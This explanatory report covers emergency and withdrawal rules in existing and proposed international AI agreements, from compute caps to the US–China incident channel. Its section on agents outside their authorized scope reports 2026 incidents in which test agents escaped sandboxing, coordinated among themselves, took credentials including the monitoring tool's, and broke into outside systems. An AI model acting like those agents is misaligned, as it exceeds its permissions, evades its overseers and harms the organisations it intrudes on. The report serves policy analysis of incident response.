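# Emergency response procedures and exit rules in international AI agreements

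## Which international AI agreements exist and which are only proposed

An international AI agreement is an arrangement between governments about how states and companies may develop, sell or use artificial intelligence. It can include an emergency procedure, which sets out steps for responding to a sudden serious incident so that members can act without negotiating first. It can also include exit rules, which set out how a member may leave and which obligations it keeps afterward.

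As of December 2026, no treaty in force limits how large an AI system anyone may train or which systems a company may release. Governments have produced a human rights convention that has not taken effect, an understanding between the United States and China about warning each other, a European Union law, and chip export controls. Researchers have drafted the most detailed rules for emergencies and exit, borrowing many of the mechanisms from older treaties, especially those on nuclear and chemical weapons.

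### How a treaty begins and ends

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or bodies such as the European Union, that binds them under international law. The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, illustrates most of the stages of making one. Negotiation took two years. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the 46 members, the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, took part. The Council's Committee of Ministers then adopted the text, which fixed its wording but did not make it binding on anyone. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the date of adoption as 17 May 2024.

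A government that signs a treaty must not undermine its purpose, but it does not yet have to carry it out. That duty depends on ratification, a state's formal consent to be bound, which usually follows approval at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must first agree to the treaty. The European Parliament gave its consent to the AI convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A state that has ratified may still have to wait for others, because many treaties enter into force (begin to bind the states that have consented) only after a set number of ratifications. The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* needs five, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and enters into force at least three months later.

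Members can amend a treaty by agreeing on new text, but unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules for withdrawal, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) quotes the relevant articles. A state may withdraw on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no exit provision, a state generally cannot withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right.

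Leaders can announce a political declaration the same afternoon they agree on it, without parliamentary approval, and a government that later drops it breaks no treaty. In November 2026, for example, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. The public knows of this agreement because US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television. No written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI).

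EU law is much firmer than either. An EU regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, and to the companies it covers, without separate ratification. Courts enforce it, and a member state cannot withdraw from a single regulation while it stays in the Union.

### The instruments that exist

The Council of Europe convention obliges its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It provides for risk and impact assessments, legal remedies, and transparency measures such as telling users when AI has generated what they see. It covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party may either apply the convention's obligations or take other suitable measures. Norway declared that it would apply the obligations, and Ukraine that it would take other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the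 convention to companies through its existing AI law, so European firms will probably notice little change. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cap the computing power that goes into a model or forbid a model's release.

In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified. The convention needs five ratifications and then a three-month wait before it enters into force, so it could not have done so by December even if four more ratifications had arrived the next day.

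China and the United States have a separate, much looser arrangement. Fudan University traces it to a November 2023 summit in San Francisco, where the two presidents agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. Officials held a first round in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" at the White House in September 2026, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. The two leaders also agreed on an incident channel, a standing line for either government to warn the other of a serious AI incident. On 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something to be set up, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and no later report of it operating has been found.

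The arrangement does not legally bind either country or limit AI training or release. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a Project Syndicate commentary, Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin call the channel only an "apparent" agreement and expect the two countries to need a long time to reach binding, verifiable agreements.

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the only one of these instruments that already legally binds the companies that build AI. It applies to any company that puts an AI system or model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single elementary calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, and the total is the usual measure of a training run's size. The developer of a model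 above this threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds.

So the figure triggers duties but does not set a ceiling. The Act has more force over release, since a company must meet the Act's obligations to sell in Europe and the Commission can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. However, the Act regulates one market, and a developer could train the same model and sell it elsewhere. Parts of the Act are still being worked out. The first harmonised technical standard under it, a voluntary one on quality management for high-risk systems, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

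Export controls come closest to limiting compute, though only indirectly. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, 42 states, including the United States and Russia but not China, keep common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. The lists cover some electronics and computers. The arrangement is political, not a treaty, and each state writes its own export law and makes its own licensing decisions.

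The most important controls on AI chips are American rules that go beyond the common lists. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to further tighten China's access to chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power. Days later, Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was the most advanced one China could buy under licence. The Straits Times reports both points in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These rules affect how much computing power a Chinese developer can obtain but don't limit what an American developer may train, and Washington can change them on its own.

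The United States has also restricted access to finished models on its own authority. In June 2026 it cut off all foreign access to the American developer Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). No international agreement required the cutoff or governed how it ended.

### The proposals

Some politicians want a treaty that sets real limits on AI. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a non-binding resolution that calls for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported the same month. Researchers and campaigners wrote the drafts that follow, and no government has adopted any of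 them.

The earliest proposed treaty text is a 14-article draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which later papers attribute to Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. States would prohibit the development, possession and use of civilian and military AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. On its face, this would outlaw many models already in service. Between that level and a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as outside audits and information security. The draft does not create an agency, but its members would promise to negotiate one and would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds.

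The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Rebecca Scholefield and two co-authors in 2025, is less restrictive. According to a summary by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group to which two of the three belong, it would require rigorous oversight of AI development above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the models, the developer's information security and its management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Training above the threshold would remain legal until the institutes objected, which makes the treaty easier to join but heavily reliant on their judgement. Scholefield and her co-authors think the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective.

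The fullest text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a probable cause of human extinction. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), an example agreement of fifteen articles with commentary. The MIRI draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, data and estimated total computation beforehand, and could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site approved in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

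Unlike Miotti's text, the draft would allow existing models to stay in use, but it would set a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of a finished model. The draft counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as further training, so that developers could not keep enlarging their existing models.

These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would have covered both. According to MIRI's *Summary*, around 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate held for two years, a training run at the limit would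 produce a model that had earlier required nine times as much computation. A fixed cap therefore becomes less strict over time, so an agreement of this kind needs a way to lower it. The drafts also count FLOP differently. Miotti's text defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, while the MIRI draft uses either 16-bit equivalents or the total in the developer's chosen format, whichever is higher.

The MIRI draft also sets a limit on chips, because inspectors can look for them but cannot count operations from outside a building. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, which performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Running at full speed, which real training never quite reaches, 16 H100s would need about two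 years to perform 10^24 operations, the threshold for prohibited training, but only a little over a week to pass 10^22, the threshold for inspection. The cluster limit is therefore a fair barrier to prohibited training, but it would do little to stop smaller runs from escaping inspection.

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus. It would set policy, adopt the budget, approve challenge inspections (short-notice inspections that one member requests of another) and appoint the Director-General. The Director-General would head the Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, check how their owners use them, monitor training runs, maintain a list of permitted training methods and propose changes to the thresholds. The Council is deliberately small because an agreement is easier to adapt when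 few states must consent.

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for the same ban, and its website has a different version of the treaty. This version would create an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs. All members sit in the Conference of the Parties and have one vote each. The Executive Council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states that the Conference elects. A Technical Secretariat replaces the Coalition Technical Body.

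MIRI concedes that the political will for its agreement does not exist. Finke's paper assumes that it has appeared, and that the NATO states and China have signed a cap on training compute much like MIRI's. The paper is about when such a cap should loosen, a question Finke thinks earlier proposals neglected, and does not offer a treaty text. It introduces the term "relaxation condition" for a condition that, once met, raises the limit for every member. Finke recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organisation works out what would count as safe enough to proceed, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke also assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, so a state that broke the agreement would mainly damage its own reputation. Finke surveys earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and finds none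 with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit clauses deal mainly with a single state that wants to leave before the goal is reached.

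## How much time an AI emergency leaves

An AI emergency may leave anywhere from minutes to more than a year to respond. The time is shortest when the model already exists. Somebody may publish or steal a dangerous model, or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself by running code or browsing the web) may act outside the scope its developer authorized. A prohibited training run takes hours to months, depending mostly on the number of chips. A state that wants to break the limits but lacks the data centres needs at least a few months, and other governments have a fair chance of noticing.

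### Agents outside their authorized scope

Two incidents in 2026 provide real figures for the time available. In both, AI agents broke into another organization's computers while OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was training or testing them. In June an agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July a large group of agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The Medicare dates below are in Australian time.

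| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents enter the victim's systems | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim notices | Week of 13 July | Only after OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI traces the breach to its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learns of the breach | 16 July | Late September |
| Public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | Late September |

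OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack gives a timeline in UTC. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws, and looked for the answers online. The test was supposed to run without internet access, but on 8 July agents reached the internet through an internal server that supplied software packages. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, they obtained the first confidential data from a Hugging Face server. By 00:50 on Monday, about 44 hours later, they were downloading the company's source code. No government could have done much in that time, even if someone had alerted it immediately.

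Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose model was behind it. Its staff used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, and could tell what the attacker had done. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them.

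Attribution came nine days after the break-in, mostly because OpenAI had not noticed what its own agents were doing. After an alert on 19 July set off an investigation, finding the link took about a day. OpenAI told Hugging Face the day the link was found and told the public the next day, so deciding to disclose it added little delay.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package server. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

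OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. A test of hacking skills is bound to set off security alarms, and stopping at every alarm would halt a lot of harmless work, but the finding of 5 July was much more serious than a routine alarm. Even so, the company's leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were coordinating. If that information did not reach them, a treaty body abroad would have been even less likely to receive it.

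Shutting down the agents was also slow. It took ten days, even though OpenAI had full control of its own computers. The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, then found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July.

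The Medicare breach is closer to what an international agreement would have to handle, since an American company's agent entered a foreign government's system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was researching medical spending and got into the portal early on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, and on 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. That makes 83 days. (Counting from 18 June, the date in the United States, to the Australian date of the email gives 84.)

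OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to detect the breach and at least 29 to decide to tell Australia. Attribution took no extra time, because OpenAI found the breach in its own records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling Australia. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

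The response took longer in Australia. OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips, and staff saw the message a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email. Services Australia had rated the impact as low and found no sign that the agent reached patient records, which may explain the pace.

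Better monitoring can greatly shorten these delays. OpenAI now watches models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorized internet use. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon as saying that this allowed the company to alert the state of New South Wales to a later breach within 48 hours. Its policy is now to notify a victim before it fully understands what happened. Older incidents are harder to find. Information Age reports that OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records for them, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and has so far informed over 100 organisations.

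Sometimes most of the delay comes from a developer deciding whether to disclose an incident. Unnamed OpenAI employees acknowledged to Reuters that they had known for weeks about a swarm of agents targeting a German wiki, and the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026). On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected model behaviour, 114 days after it discovered some of the cases on 25 May (Financial Express, *Self-generated prompts & deception*). Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

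OpenAI has since set itself deadlines for reporting unexpected model behaviour. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, but complex cases have no fixed timetable (Gulf News, *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). The company said that the Hugging Face attack would have counted as complex (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). The deadlines are therefore loosest for the incidents that other governments would most want to hear about, and they are voluntary, unlike a treaty duty to report.

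### Released and stolen models

OpenAI could at least shut its model down, because the weights were on its own servers. Weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training produces and that make up the finished model. OpenAI moved its model's weights to restricted storage and removed the copies researchers had been using.

Nobody can shut down every copy of an AI model once its developer has published the weights. The weights are a file that anyone can download, copy and run on a computer that never contacts the developer. Releasing an improved version does not replace the copies that people already have, and users can remove many safeguards with a little further training. If the European Commission ordered a recall under the AI Act, the developer would have to stop distributing the file, but copies on private computers would keep working.

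In July, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the material looked like hacking. They switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and ran it on their own machines, so none of the attacker's data or the credentials it contained left the company. An attacker who runs a published model is also free from a provider's rules.

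Governments can still slow the spread. Hosting sites can take the file down and cloud companies can refuse to run it. These steps help most in the first hours, before many people have a copy. The largest models need more computing power than most people own, so limiting access to rented chips would stop some users from running them, although a small model may run on a single good computer.

After that, governments and companies have to rely on defences against whatever the model makes possible. For hacking, this means repairing the flaws the model can exploit, replacing exposed passwords and keys, and giving defenders a capable model of their own. Hugging Face advises organisations to choose and vet such a model before an incident. Within days, it closed the flaws that had let the agents in. Defences against a model that helps people make biological weapons would take far longer, since they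 involve vaccines and laboratories.

Theft leaves slightly more time to respond than publication does. A thief usually has reason to keep the weights private, so for a time only one group may hold the stolen copy, and police or intelligence services might find it. However, the developer may not know about the theft, and seizing one copy would not prove that no others exist. For both theft and publication, prevention is much more useful than a fast response. An emergency power to block a release is useful only if somebody tests the model and can use the power before the weights go online.

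### A prohibited training run

The size of a training run and the number of chips determine roughly how long it takes. The MIRI draft's ban starts at 10^24 FLOP. An H100 performs at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, but chips spend part of a training run waiting for data from memory or from each other. Engineers call the share of peak speed that they actually achieve utilization. At an assumed utilization of 40%, the calculation is:

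10^24 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds ≈ 29,000 chip-days

A chip-day is one chip running for one day. Dividing the chip-days by the number of chips gives the length of the run in days, and the other columns show the effect of lower or higher utilization.

| H100 chips | 20% utilization | 40% utilization | 60% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 years | 5 years | 3.3 years |
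| 1,000 | 59 days | 29 days | 20 days |
| 10,000 | 6 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| 100,000 | 14 hours | 7 hours | 5 hours |

Doubling utilization halves the time. The 40% assumed here is close to the 50% that Scher and colleagues use in their own cost estimates, which are for a newer chip. At 50%, 1,000 H100s would need 23 days. The number of chips matters far more. Inspectors have weeks to notice a run on 1,000 chips, and governments have time to meet, but a run on 100,000 could start and finish within a working day. The times in the bottom row are probably too short, since keeping so many chips busy on one job is hard and some will fail, but even a few days would leave very little time for diplomacy.

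These figures cover only the training run. Beforehand, a developer has to collect data, write and debug the code, and test it at small scale. Afterwards, the developer usually trains the model further to follow instructions or use tools, and tests what it can do. These steps can add months for a developer starting from nothing.

But the parties to an agreement cannot count on those months as warning. Small trial runs need no approval under the MIRI draft, and much of the other preparation looks like ordinary work, so a developer could do most of it legally before starting the prohibited run. The draft does restrict some research into better training methods, and Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations, so a tip might arrive before the run starts, but only if someone talks.

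The available time also shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a model that takes 29 days to train on 1,000 chips would take about ten days on the same hardware a year later.

Stopping a training run before it reaches the limit may not be enough. Developers save copies of a model's weights throughout training, and a copy saved after nine-tenths of the planned computation may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Someone could also move that copy and finish the training elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore have to secure the weights as well as switch off the chips.

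### A state that builds up to break the limits

Breakout time is the time between deciding to exceed the agreed limits and having the prohibited AI system. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means the time a state would need to make enough material for one bomb. For AI, it includes the time needed to obtain chips, build and power a place to run them, and prepare and complete the training run.

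A state that already has large data centres, as the United States and China do, can skip the first two steps. If it has also prepared in advance, its breakout time could be a matter of days. If a government expelled inspectors, they could report it at once, but the chips would still be in the country.

A state that has to build a data centre first needs longer. Finke cites figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. The fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took around four months, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, is due to take 12 months. Finke imagines that a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a run at the limit and starts building. Members would want to be free to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead of that state, so Finke bases the notice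 period for withdrawal on the four-month figure.

However, that scenario assumes a fairly high limit, about as much computation as a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. A state could pass the MIRI draft's limit with much less computation. Ten thousand H100s could do it in about three days, and would draw something like 15 megawatts with their servers and cooling, under 2% of a gigawatt. An existing industrial building with a good power connection might be able to house them. Finke acknowledges that building times could fall if the smallest restricted data centre is easier to build. A stricter limit may therefore give less warning of a build-up.

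Monitoring AI chips would restore some of the warning time. Scher and colleagues point out that frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and they propose finding these chips through sales records, power consumption and intelligence work. If other states notice the purchase, they gain the whole construction period as extra time to respond. Finke's four-month figure applies if members have no reliable way to predict or prevent such a build-up.

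A lagging state also needs more than chips and buildings. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of China's. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Under an agreement between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Members would therefore probably have more time to respond to a country outside the agreement than to a breach by one of the two leaders, unless the outside country stole a model and built on it.

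## Warning other governments of an AI incident

No agreement in force specifically obliges one government to warn another about an AI incident. The United States and China have agreed to set up an incident channel, but neither is known to have published what would count as an incident, who would answer a warning or how quickly. States have for decades had similar duties to report nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, and the EU sets deadlines for AI companies to report serious incidents to its own regulator. Negotiators could copy most of the missing details from these rules. It will be harder to make companies notice incidents in time, and to make governments report the ones that embarrass them.

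### The steps of a warning

Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally shuts down a hospital in Shanghai. The company has to notice, then tell the US government. Officials decide whether the incident meets the notification threshold, which is the type or severity of incident that triggers a duty to warn other states. If it does, the US government sends a message to the Chinese government, which acknowledges it, and technical staff on both sides share initial facts.

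Detection can be the slowest step. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find its agent's June break-in at Australia's Medicare portal. A reporting deadline for governments would not have shortened this delay, since no government knew there was anything to report. The victim may notice first, but a hospital whose computers have failed may not know that an AI agent caused the failure, or whose agent it was.

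Companies may then wait before they report, because they want more facts or fear lawsuits. The law does not always require them to report quickly. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state office has no direct channel to the Chinese government, so somebody would still have to pass the report to the federal government. A company can also warn the affected country directly, as OpenAI did with Australia, but OpenAI's email sat in a public inbox for a day and a half.

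The official who receives a report has to judge it with incomplete information. In July, Hugging Face could describe the attack on its systems four days before anyone knew whose agents were behind it. An official who waits to be certain of the cause will warn too late, but if they pass on every anomaly, other governments may stop reading the messages. Agencies may also disagree about whether to warn, since an intelligence service might prefer to keep quiet about an intrusion that has given it useful access.

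A warning can go unread if the contact has changed jobs or the office is closed for the weekend. The recipient also has to know that it is genuine, and email is a poor choice if AI agents may already be inside the ministry's mail system. An acknowledgement shows that a responsible person has read the message, though not that they believe it. Without one, the sender has to guess whether silence means a broken line or a hostile decision.

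The victim can do little until it knows when the agents got in, which passwords they took, which internet addresses they used and whether they are still running. The US government probably does not have this information, so this step again depends on the company.

### The US–China channel

At talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, American officials wanted to discuss AI that escapes human control. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed the worry as academic and quickly turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it claims.

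The two governments did reach one agreement in 2024. Meeting in Peru that November, they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but he says it did not seem particularly interested.

That changed in spring 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that people in government and industry regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Ahead of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly explored reviving the idea of an emergency channel. A senior official told reporters that they had not yet decided what it would look like or how formal it would be. During the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models out of the hands of "non-state bad actors" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard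 Most Powerful Models*). This was an easier subject than incident warnings, because a protocol against criminals and terrorists does not require either government to report its own companies' failures.

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the next talks, in the United States just before the September summit, and the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry placed the talks within the two countries' trade consultations and called them the first China–US dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so it evidently did not count the earlier talks in Geneva.

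The two governments then published separate accounts of what Trump and Xi had agreed. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Foreign Ministry, lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. It covers the incident channel in one sentence, which says the two countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

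The White House version is almost the same, but it calls the technology "super intelligence" and puts the next exchange "by" November. The White House also claims that both leaders agreed to the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that Beijing would say only that it "respects the US side's wording". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident, and the Chinese text has no definition either. Neither account names a contact or sets a response time.

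The governments also seem to want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". Three days after the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for making AI benefit everyone and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two countries could still warn each other despite this disagreement, but American officials may resist adding detailed rules if they see each one as a step toward global regulation.

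In his speech of 10 November, Bessent gave no start date for the channel and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to China's state news agency, Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent afterwards announced a result on human involvement in military decisions, and press reports of his remarks mention no progress on the channel.

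The officials' dialogue was apparently a separate meeting. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. It is unclear whether the meeting took place, and neither government is known to have since announced triggers, contact points or response times.

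### What the two governments would have to agree

Paul Triolo, who specialises in China and technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each country first needs a domestic system that makes its major AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about an incident. They would probably also need dedicated technical staff, in their existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

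Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. An incident can meet one threshold but not the other. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, but Chan's probably would not have, because Services Australia rated the impact as low.

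A low threshold could produce many messages, given that OpenAI alone has informed over 100 organisations of past incidents. But officials would get regular practice using the channel, and they would sometimes hear about an intrusion before it did damage. Under a high threshold, they might first use the channel during a crisis, with people they had never spoken to. Two levels would probably work better than one, with technical staff exchanging routine notices and senior officials hearing only about the worst cases. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

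Sisson also distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A warning matters most at first, when the victim may be unable to tell them apart. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking. A message calling the incident an accident is weak evidence, since an attacker could send the same one. It is more convincing if it includes details the victim can check against its own records, and if the agents then stop.

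Chinese state media have published a more detailed agenda than either the Chinese or the US government has. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports that the two governments ran short of time in September and left the specifics for November. It suggests that they first agree on what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one of them fails to report. The last item is ambitious, since even the nuclear accident convention sets no penalty for failing to report.

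A warning channel also needs someone to answer messages. Bessent and He have the authority to negotiate one, but finance and trade officials are not an obvious choice to receive a technical warning in the middle of the night. Keeping AI within the trade consultations is also risky, because a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt both.

### Existing duties to notify

The Soviet Union publicly acknowledged the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 two days after it happened, and only after a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. Governments responded with the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state, similarly require states to report disease outbreaks and other health risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to companies rather than governments. Signing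 it is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

| | 1986 nuclear convention | International Health Regulations | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The state responsible for the facility or activity | The state where the event occurs | The developer of the model |
| Trigger | An actual or likely radioactive release that may cross a border and affect safety in another state | An event that may be a public health emergency of international concern | A serious incident involving the model |
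| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
| Recipient | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The World Health Organization (WHO) | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Content | Time, place and nature of the accident, then its cause, the release, weather, measurements and protective measures | Health measures taken, then laboratory results, the source of the risk, and numbers of cases and deaths | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response |

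The code's deadline depends on the harm. A developer has 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The five-day category includes theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. After the first report, the developer sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

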